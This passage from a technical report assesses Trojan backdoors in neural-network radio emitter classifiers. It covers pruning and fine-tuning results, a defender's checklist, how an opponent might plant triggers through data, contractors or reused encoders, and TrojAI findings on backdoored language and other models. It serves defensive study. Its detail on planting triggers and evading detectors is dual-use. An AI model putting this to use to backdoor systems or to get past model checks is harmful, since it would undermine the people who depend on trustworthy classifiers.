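Zhao and colleagues gave their defender clean data equal to 30% of the training set. They pruned half the neurons, then fine-tuned the network at the original learning rate (the size of each training step) or at five times that rate. The table shows the success rate of the explanation-guided trigger, in percent.

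| Dataset | Network | Before | Pruned | Fine-pruned, normal rate | Fine-pruned, five times the rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ORACLE | Fully connected | 99.5 | 83.4 | 95.9 | 38.5 |
| | Convolutional | 97.9 | 97.6 | 96.8 | 63.8 |
| | Recurrent | 97.1 | 93.1 | 79.9 | 18.1 |
| | Spectrogram | 93.8 | 87.3 | 89.6 | 29.7 |
| WiSig | Fully connected | 99.4 | 99.1 | 94.8 | 20.6 |
| | Convolutional | 97.8 | 96.2 | 96.3 | 70.7 |
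| | Recurrent | 97.8 | 93.5 | 75.9 | 31.8 |
| | Spectrogram | 99.2 | 88.1 | 97.1 | 39.9 |
| CORES | Fully connected | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 34.3 |
| | Convolutional | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 47.1 |
| | Recurrent | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.6 | 26.9 |
| | Spectrogram | 100.0 | 90.0 | 99.9 | 7.6 |

Pruning did little to stop the attacks, which suggests that ordinary signals and the trigger use many of the same neurons. Fine-tuning at the normal learning rate sometimes partly reversed the gains from pruning. At five times that rate, the attacks' success rate fell sharply but unevenly, to between 7.6% and 70.7%. The two cruder triggers, Gaussian noise and the overwritten first samples, were defeated in most cases, but they still succeeded 42% and 51% of the time on ORACLE's convolutional network, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as defeated.

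The Wi-Fi results don't include clean accuracy after the repair. Large training steps can erase more than the network's response to the trigger, and a network that had lost everything it learned would also have a low attack success rate. A defender needs both clean accuracy and attack success rate before accepting a repaired model.

A defender with that much trustworthy data could more simply train a new network on it from scratch. The new network can't inherit a Trojan from the old weights, but it may be less accurate because it is trained on less data. Zhao and colleagues don't report how the two options compare.

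Fine-tuning was less effective against the Trojan in a pre-trained encoder. Zhao and colleagues retrained different shares of the encoder's parameters on clean data, and in most cases the triggers still caused high error rates. The error rate dropped slightly in only one model, a small one that takes I/Q samples as input, when they retrained 60% of its parameters. They didn't use pruning because it can damage the general features that make an encoder worth downloading.

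Any wrong label counts as a successful attack in these results, so the error rate could stay high even if fine-tuning had broken the link between each trigger and its fixed output.

All these experimenters tested their repairs with the trigger they had planted. A defender who never found the trigger can't do this, and accuracy on clean signals may be high after fine-tuning whether or not the Trojan remains.

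### Defences built for radio in 2025 and 2026

There seems to be little recent work on defences specifically for Trojans in modulation or emitter classifiers. Salmi and Bogucka leave a defence against their clipping attack to future work.

The nearest research concerns semantic communication, in which neural networks at both ends try to convey the meaning of a message instead of its exact bits. In April 2026, *Toward Polymorphic Backdoor against Semantic Communication via Intensity-Based Poisoning* reported finding no defence made for Trojans in such systems. In June, *Wireless Backdoor Attack and Defense for Semantic Communications over Multiple Access Channel* proposed one. The attacker in that paper injects a weak waveform into a channel that two transmitters share, causing errors in the messages of only one of them. The defence trains the receiver to recover the correct meaning even when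 the trigger is present. Because it is "trigger-aware", only a defender who has the trigger or can reconstruct it can use it.

Two other methods resemble Trojan removal but may leave a Trojan in place. *IPRU* (2026) makes an emitter classifier "unlearn" a particular drone by adding one fixed disturbance to its spectrograms. The model's weights don't change, so a Trojan in them would remain. *Design and Verification of Robust Modulation Recognition Framework Under Blind Adversarial Attacks* describes a network that cleans signals before classification by suppressing unusual internal features. In simulations with 12 modulations, it restored accuracy under adversarial attacks to 83.2–89.3%. It might also weaken some triggers, but the simulations included no Trojan. If the cleaning network learned from poisoned recordings, it could treat the trigger as part of a normal signal and preserve it.

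### An order of work for the defender

The cheapest checks come first, and an early result may make the later ones unnecessary.

1. **Keep the evidence.** Save untouched copies of the model, the training data and any pre-trained encoder, with a record of who supplied each. Fine-tuning could erase the only proof of a Trojan.
2. **Collect a small trusted dataset.** Record known transmitters with equipment under the defender's control, on several days and with several receivers. Nearly every later step needs these signals, and some of them should stay out of all training so that they can test the result.
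3. **Check the labels.** Count the records in each class and compare labels with transmission logs. For modulation data, also compare the signals' statistics with their labels. This takes hours and can expose a careless poison-label attack.
4. **Cluster the training data, one label at a time.** Compare any split with the day, receiver and noise level of the recordings. If these don't explain it, inspect the records in both groups, then train again without the suspicious ones.
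5. **Retrain from scratch if the data pass.** A new model trained in-house removes any Trojan that a contractor put into the old one. It should not start from the supplier's encoder. If the developer can't do without that encoder, it remains a suspect even after fine-tuning.
6. **Search the model if retraining isn't possible.** Run Neural Cleanse and a check of the final layer's weights, and compare the results with those from clean models of the same design. To find out what these methods can miss, an authorised laboratory can also run them on test models with known Trojans.
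7. **Test every candidate trigger.** If the search finds a suspicious pattern, apply it to trusted signals from every class and to clean models. A pattern that works equally well on the clean models reveals an ordinary weakness, not a Trojan.
8. **Repair only as a last resort.** Fine-tune at more than one learning rate, and measure clean accuracy and the success of any recovered trigger each time. If there is no recovered trigger, treat the Trojan as possibly still present.
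9. **Monitor the working system with a second classifier.** It should come from different data and, if possible, use measurements chosen by an engineer instead of learned features. Save the raw samples whenever the two disagree or STRIP raises an alarm. Because most alarms will be false, an analyst should look for repeated disagreements about the same emitter before suspecting a trigger.

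## Judging the risk to a military emitter-identification system

In published attacks, the attacker controls some of the training data, the labels or the network itself. Whether a hostile state could get similar access to a military emitter classifier depends on how armed forces collect and label their recordings. Its interest in doing so would depend on what a Trojan offers that ordinary deception doesn't.

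### How a force learns what an emitter is

*Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare in NATO* (Bronk, 2025), a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how recorded signals usually become mission data, the files that a particular aircraft's warning receiver and jammer use to recognise signals and respond to them. Aircraft and satellites record enemy transmissions in bulk. Analysts pick out the unfamiliar signals, tentatively identify them and, ideally, match each one to a system whose position they already know. They then add or revise an entry in a national or NATO threat library. Other centres turn the library into mission data.

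The label for a new signal can come from knowing where the emitter is. In early 2022, American F-35s patrolling NATO's eastern border detected a Russian SA-20 air-defence system operating in a "war mode" that NATO had never recorded, and the aircraft failed to identify it. Other intelligence had already located an SA-20 there, so analysts could match the signal to the system by its location. Bronk assumes that the signal then went into allied libraries.

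The US Air Force's procedures, set out in the Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021), also draw on imagery, the study of foreign equipment and open sources. The data cover friendly, neutral and commercial emitters as well as hostile ones, because a receiver has to recognise them all. If a known emitter seems to have changed, a reprogramming centre can ask intelligence analysts whether the change is real, but it starts work without waiting for their answer. An urgent update should reach units within 72 hours. Losey (2024), in *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates*, reported a wing commander's view that three hours was within reach, a turnaround that would leave little time to question a suspicious recording.

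NATO members also exchange, review and update emitter information through the alliance's shared database, SCORPIO, according to Daniel (2025) in *Canada hosts first post-pandemic NATO Electronic Warfare Advisory Group meeting*. Canada's electronic warfare centre produces mission data for navy, air force and army systems deployed worldwide.

Much emitter identification doesn't need a neural network. The textbook *ELINT* describes it as comparing measured parameters with the limits expected for each type of emitter. Someone could put a false entry in a library of these limits, but an analyst could read the entry and correct it. The Trojans discussed here need a trained model, where the false association is spread across weights that nobody can read directly.

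### How far neural networks have taken over

The clearest public evidence of machine learning in electronic support is its use in sorting recordings. Fighters and satellites now collect far more signals than analysts can examine by hand, so software removes the known ones and flags those that are new or slightly changed. Bronk reports that the Royal Air Force used fairly simple AI tools from industry on large datasets from one of its front-line platforms, and that the speed of analysis rose by over 21,000%, making it more than 200 times as fast.

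A report by Military Embedded Systems, *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions*, describes a commercial DroneShield system designed to identify both known drone signals and ones missing from its catalogue. The description comes from the company's own announcement and gives no error rates.

A "cognitive" electronic warfare system would go further by analysing an unfamiliar signal, proposing an identity and generating a suitable jamming signal within moments. Bronk reports some progress in the US Air Force but sees major technical and organisational obstacles to fielding such systems at scale. One is that allied receivers might mistake a newly generated jamming signal for a hostile one.

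None of these accounts describes a force that relies on a neural network alone to identify an individual transmitter, though classified systems may rely on them more heavily. The risk depends less on the type of network than on how its output is used. A network that suggests a label to an analyst is much less dangerous than one that selects which recordings the analyst sees.

### Planting a Trojan by transmission alone

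A military force trains its classifiers partly on its opponent's transmissions. The opponent therefore chooses some of the training signals without breaking into any system, though it doesn't choose the labels.

Suppose an opponent operates a coastal surveillance radar and a missile radar. For several years it adds a small feature to the coastal radar's signal, which the other side records and labels "coastal radar". A network trained on these authentic, correctly labeled recordings might learn to associate the feature with that label. In a war, the missile radar would send the same feature, and the network might classify the missile radar as a coastal radar.

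However, training would do little to strengthen the association. In a poison-label attack, only the trigger predicts the false labels. Here the training data would contain no examples of the missile radar with the feature. The coastal radar's examples would have many other characteristics that identify it equally well, so the feature might be only one of many that the network uses. The published clean-label attacks overcome this problem by editing stored records or changing the loss function, which an attacker transmitting from a distance cannot do.

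The opponent also can't tell which recordings entered the training set, how the force processed them or whether the Trojan formed. In published attacks, researchers measure success by testing the poisoned model. An opponent that only transmits might not learn whether the Trojan works until it switches on a missile radar within range of hostile aircraft, and few commanders would risk a missile battery that way.

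An opponent has some control over which signals a collector receives. Bronk notes that radar operators are likely to limit their emissions more carefully near known intelligence aircraft than near fighters. An opponent could also transmit a chosen signal when it knows such an aircraft is nearby. But the trigger would have to survive different propagation paths and receivers, and software that searches for slightly changed signals might flag it for an analyst.

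Validation might not help the defender much. The US procedure is to check whether a changed parameter is a true capability or mode of the system. A deliberately transmitted feature would pass this check because the radar does send it. To get a false label as well, the opponent would have to deceive analysts who check the identification against imagery, location and other intelligence.

The table compares the main published attacks with what this opponent could do.

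| Attack | What the attacker controls | What an opponent that only transmits would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Phase rotation (Davaslioglu and Sagduyu) | Stored samples and their labels | The labels |
| Hidden patch (Huang, Liu and Wang) | Stored samples of the target class, computed with the network's features | Precise control of the samples, and the features |
| Amplifier clipping (Salmi and Bogucka) | Signals before transmission, and labels sample by sample | The labels |
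| Trigger trained with the network (Tang and colleagues) | The whole training process | Control of training |
| Patch built from the target's records (Zhao and colleagues) | A tenth of the training records, with their labels | Access to the files and labels |
| Noise bursts for an encoder (Zhao and colleagues) | An encoder that the victim later downloads | A way to supply the encoder |

None of these studies shows a Trojan planted by transmission alone. The clipping attack comes closest, but it still depends on changed labels.

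Transmissions can corrupt training data in a less precise way, through ordinary poisoning rather than a Trojan. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu cite earlier work in which an attacker jams a radio while it is sensing the spectrum, so that the radio can't build a reliable classifier from the data it collects.

A laboratory could test the transmission route fairly cheaply. It would add a feature to one emitter's signal, label all the recordings correctly, and train several networks on them. It would then transmit the feature from a different emitter and compare the networks' outputs with those of clean models. If the feature rarely changed the label even in a cabled test, the defender could give this route a low priority.

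### Insiders, contractors, shared data and reused encoders

An insider who can edit labels or training code has the access that the published attacks assume, and could do far more than an attacker transmitting from a distance. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) point out that insiders already have credentials and know the systems. They cite press reports that an intern at ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, sabotaged model training by altering code. That case involved no known trigger, but it suggests that even junior staff can sometimes interfere with training.

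Contractors may have similar access. The American company SRC says on its website's *Research & Development* page that it has created thousands of emitter descriptions for the main US reprogramming database. The Royal Air Force's sorting tools also came from industry. Nothing suggests that these companies have done anything wrong, but an assessment limited to uniformed staff would leave out many of the people who shape the data and software.

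Tang and colleagues place their attacker at a commercial training service. A military force is unlikely to upload secret recordings to such a service, but a cleared contractor that trains a model on a classified network would be in much the same position as that attacker. Secrecy keeps most outsiders away from the data, but it also reduces the number of people who can check the contractor's work.

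When allies share data, one with better collection can correct another's mistake, but a false entry can also spread to every member that accepts it. In *Why NATO Needs a Federated EW Cloud Architecture*, the alliance's Joint Air Power Competence Centre proposes processing current observations alongside validated mission and emitter data. Keeping the two visibly separate would matter for security, since a new observation shouldn't be treated as validated merely because several systems have copied it.

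A reused encoder is the easiest attack route to overlook. Secrecy makes labelled military recordings especially scarce, so a developer may start from a network that someone else trained on public signals. But the attacker can't choose which label each trigger will produce, so this route would be better suited to causing confusion than to disguising a particular radar.

### What other evidence does to a false label

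An emitter label usually comes with other evidence about the emitter. Suppose a missile radar carries a trigger that makes a network label it a civilian navigation radar. Its pulses may still arrive at intervals that no navigation radar uses, and its bearing may point to a known missile site. Curtiss-Wright, which makes defence electronics, describes a NATO protocol that lets platforms share detections within seconds and work out an emitter's position, which the trigger doesn't change.

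These checks have to be independent. If ten aircraft use copies of the same Trojaned network, the same trigger can make all ten produce the same wrong label, so their agreement doesn't confirm it. A rule based on pulse timing or a photograph of the site provides separate evidence for or against the label.

A false label can be worse than no label, because analysts may not give a familiar signal the attention they would give an unknown one. If a Trojaned network classifies a hostile signal as a known commercial emitter, automated sorting software may set the recording aside before anyone compares it with other evidence. A force can reduce this risk by sending analysts a random sample of the discarded signals and by never discarding a signal on the network's label alone.

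Retraining from scratch can remove a trojan, but if the archived recordings contain the trigger, every new network trained on them may learn it again. Frequent updates don't necessarily mean frequent retraining, because an update to the parameter library might not change the neural network.

### Cheaper ways to deceive

An opponent's strongest alternatives to a Trojan are methods that need no access to the other side's model. According to Bronk, operators can reprogram most of the notable Russian and Chinese ground-based and naval radars through a USB connection, and regularly do so to change the radars' signals. An opponent can therefore keep a waveform in reserve and use it for the first time in war.

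According to a RAND report on US reprogramming, adversaries are making their emitters more complex and adaptable, and so harder to identify. In *人工智能擦亮“千里眼”* (2026), an article in China's *PLA Daily* on AI and radar, Wu Zhijian describes radars that collect data on interference and adjust their own parameters during combat. The article is about resisting jamming, not deceiving classifiers, but a radar that changes its waveform to resist jamming will also make old recordings less useful for identifying it.

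| Method | What the opponent needs | What the other side may notice | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | Discipline and another source of information | The emitter's absence, or the platform through other sensors | The radar can't do its job |
| New waveform | A reprogrammable emitter and an unused mode | An unknown signal | Once recorded, analysts can identify it |
| Imitation | Knowledge of another emitter's signal | A familiar signal in the wrong place | Pulse timing or hardware flaws may differ |
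| Decoy | An extra transmitter in a believable position | An emitter where imagery shows no matching system | The transmitter costs money and may attract an attack |
| Trojan | Influence over training, and a trigger that survives reception | A familiar label that conflicts with other evidence | The opponent may not know whether it works |

These comparisons are judgements, since no published trial has tested the five methods against the same receiver and compared their costs. A new waveform would often be the natural choice for an opponent that only wants to avoid recognition for a few hours. It works against both parameter libraries and neural networks, and the opponent can test it on its own receivers. The opponent could also combine methods, for example by giving a decoy a trigger that makes the network label it a missile radar.

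### Why an opponent might still want a Trojan

A Trojan could be valuable because it has no effect until the opponent uses it. A new waveform loses much of its surprise after its first use, when aircraft record it and analysts begin to add it to their libraries. A Trojaned model can pass its acceptance test, enter service and behave normally for years. When the trigger appears, the model gives a plausible answer instead of reporting an unknown signal, which may delay an investigation.

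One successful insertion could also affect every copy of the model. Australia, Canada and the UK share a reprogramming laboratory for the F-35, and the US Air Force has tested the delivery of a library update to an F-16 in flight. Systems like these are meant to distribute corrections quickly, and they could distribute a Trojaned network just as quickly. Platforms that normally check one another could then all make the same mistake. Using different models on different platforms would limit the damage but would require more testing and maintenance.

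Widespread copying of the model also helps the defender, because a single captured trigger would let the force test every copy, withdraw the model and search old recordings for earlier uses. An opponent would therefore probably save the Trojan for an important operation. But the longer it waited, the more likely the force would be to replace the model, change its receivers or stop using the classifier.

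A Trojan is most worrying when someone with access to the model's training can plant it, many platforms depend on the same model, and the system acts on the model's output before a person checks it. If one of these conditions is missing, an opponent has more reason to choose another method.

### Voting over several segments

A force may classify many segments of a transmission and take the majority label. This affects how reliable a trigger has to be. Suppose the network can give only two labels, the true one and the target. If the trigger works on each segment with probability *p*, and the 25 segments are independent, the chance that the target wins is

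$$P = \sum_{k=13}^{25}\binom{25}{k}p^k(1-p)^{25-k}$$

A trigger that works 60% of the time wins about 85% of these votes, while one that works 40% of the time wins about 15%. Voting therefore helps the attacker if the trigger works more than half the time, and the defender if it works less often than that.

Real segments from one transmission aren't independent, because they share the same equipment and echoes. If a second transmitter sends the trigger with the wrong phase, the error may affect all 25 segments. The effective-sample-size formula used earlier for over-the-air tests gives a rough estimate of the effect. With a correlation of 0.1 between segments, 25 votes carry about as much information as seven independent ones.

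| Independent votes, or their equivalent | Target wins if the trigger works 60% of the time | Target wins if the trigger works 40% of the time |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 7 | 71% | 29% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |

Dependence between segments can help an attacker whose trigger usually fails. If a trigger works on 90% of segments in four passes out of ten, when the radio path is favourable, and on about 7% in the other six, it works on about 40% of segments overall. The majority vote will nearly always go to the target in the favourable passes and nearly never in the others, so the attacker wins about 40% of the time, rather than the 15% expected if segments were independent. Voting across different days, receivers and positions would protect the defender better than cutting one recording into more segments.

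The two-label example also understates the danger for a classifier with many emitters if the force accepts whichever label gets the most votes. Suppose 40% of segments receive the target label, 20% receive the true one, and the rest are spread thinly over dozens of others. With 25 independent segments, the target label will get more votes than the true one nearly nine times in ten, even though it usually won't have a majority. Requiring more than half the votes would leave many of these signals unidentified, which is often safer than misidentifying them.

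### What governments have done

DARPA's Radio Frequency Machine Learning Systems programme, announced in 2017, aimed to build networks that learn features directly from radio signals, including features that distinguish individual transmitters. Its main goal was to create this capability, and its existence doesn't show that the resulting systems can resist Trojans.

SABER, a later DARPA programme, aims to test AI systems by attacking them. DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) describes a 24-month effort to build a red team, a group that imitates an adversary, and to run exercises in realistic battlefield settings. The agency argues that laboratory demonstrations may not reflect military operations because they often give researchers complete control of the data and access to the model's inner workings. The programme page, DARPA's *SABER*, states that nobody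 has practically demonstrated the "theoretical" attacks on AI in operational settings.

SABER's exercises concern autonomous ground and air vehicles, not electronic support. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) specifies discriminative AI, which assigns inputs to categories, and allows attacks on the system that runs the model. An emitter classifier fits that description, so some of the methods could carry over, but a good result for a vehicle's camera would be very little evidence about a radio receiver.

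The largest public effort on Trojans was TrojAI, started in 2020 by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency. It gave competing teams large sets of clean and Trojaned models and asked them to tell the two apart. The models covered images, language, reinforcement learning and cybersecurity, including the detection of malicious network traffic. Reese and colleagues don't list radio signals among the domains.

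Several of the programme's findings still matter for radio. Detectors that worked in one domain often failed in another, and adapting them took significant work. No method could remove a Trojan with certainty while leaving the model's normal performance intact. The teams also found "natural Trojans", shortcuts that clean models learn by accident, such as associating cows with grass. A radio network that identifies a coastal radar by one incidental feature would have the same weakness, whether or not the radar's owner put it there on purpose.

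TrojAI also examined Trojans that work only some of the time. Reese and colleagues point out that a low success rate may be enough if the attacker can present the trigger repeatedly, which is often possible with a radar that sends thousands of pulses. In a test with question-answering models, detectors did almost as well on these weaker Trojans as on strong ones. In a test with only 12 larger language models, four detectors that had been perfect on strong Trojans were much less consistent on weaker ones, and the worst fell to roughly random guessing. A Trojan too unreliable to win every vote may therefore still be hard to find.

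In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a revised taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*. It classes Trojans as backdoor poisoning attacks and treats control of training data and control of labels as separate capabilities. A threat assessment for emitter identification should list the two separately rather than just "data poisoning", because an opponent that only transmits has some influence over the data but normally none over the labels.

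Two months later, US agencies and partners in Australia, New Zealand and the UK issued joint guidance, *AI Data Security*, which recommends tracking where data came from and using cryptographic hashes and digital signatures to reveal unauthorised changes. These measures would help against an insider who altered recordings or labels after collection. They wouldn't detect a trigger that the opponent had transmitted, because the stored file would be a faithful copy of what the antenna received. To find a transmitted trigger, the force has to compare recordings of the same emitter from different times and places, and test whether the network depends too heavily on one feature.

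No case of a Trojan in a military emitter classifier seems to be publicly known. In January 2026, Reese and colleagues wrote that hidden triggers were "not currently being seen in the wild" in AI systems generally. They also reported that running TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories had revealed no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Those searches didn't cover classified radio models, and a force that found a Trojan in one would have good reason to keep the discovery secret.
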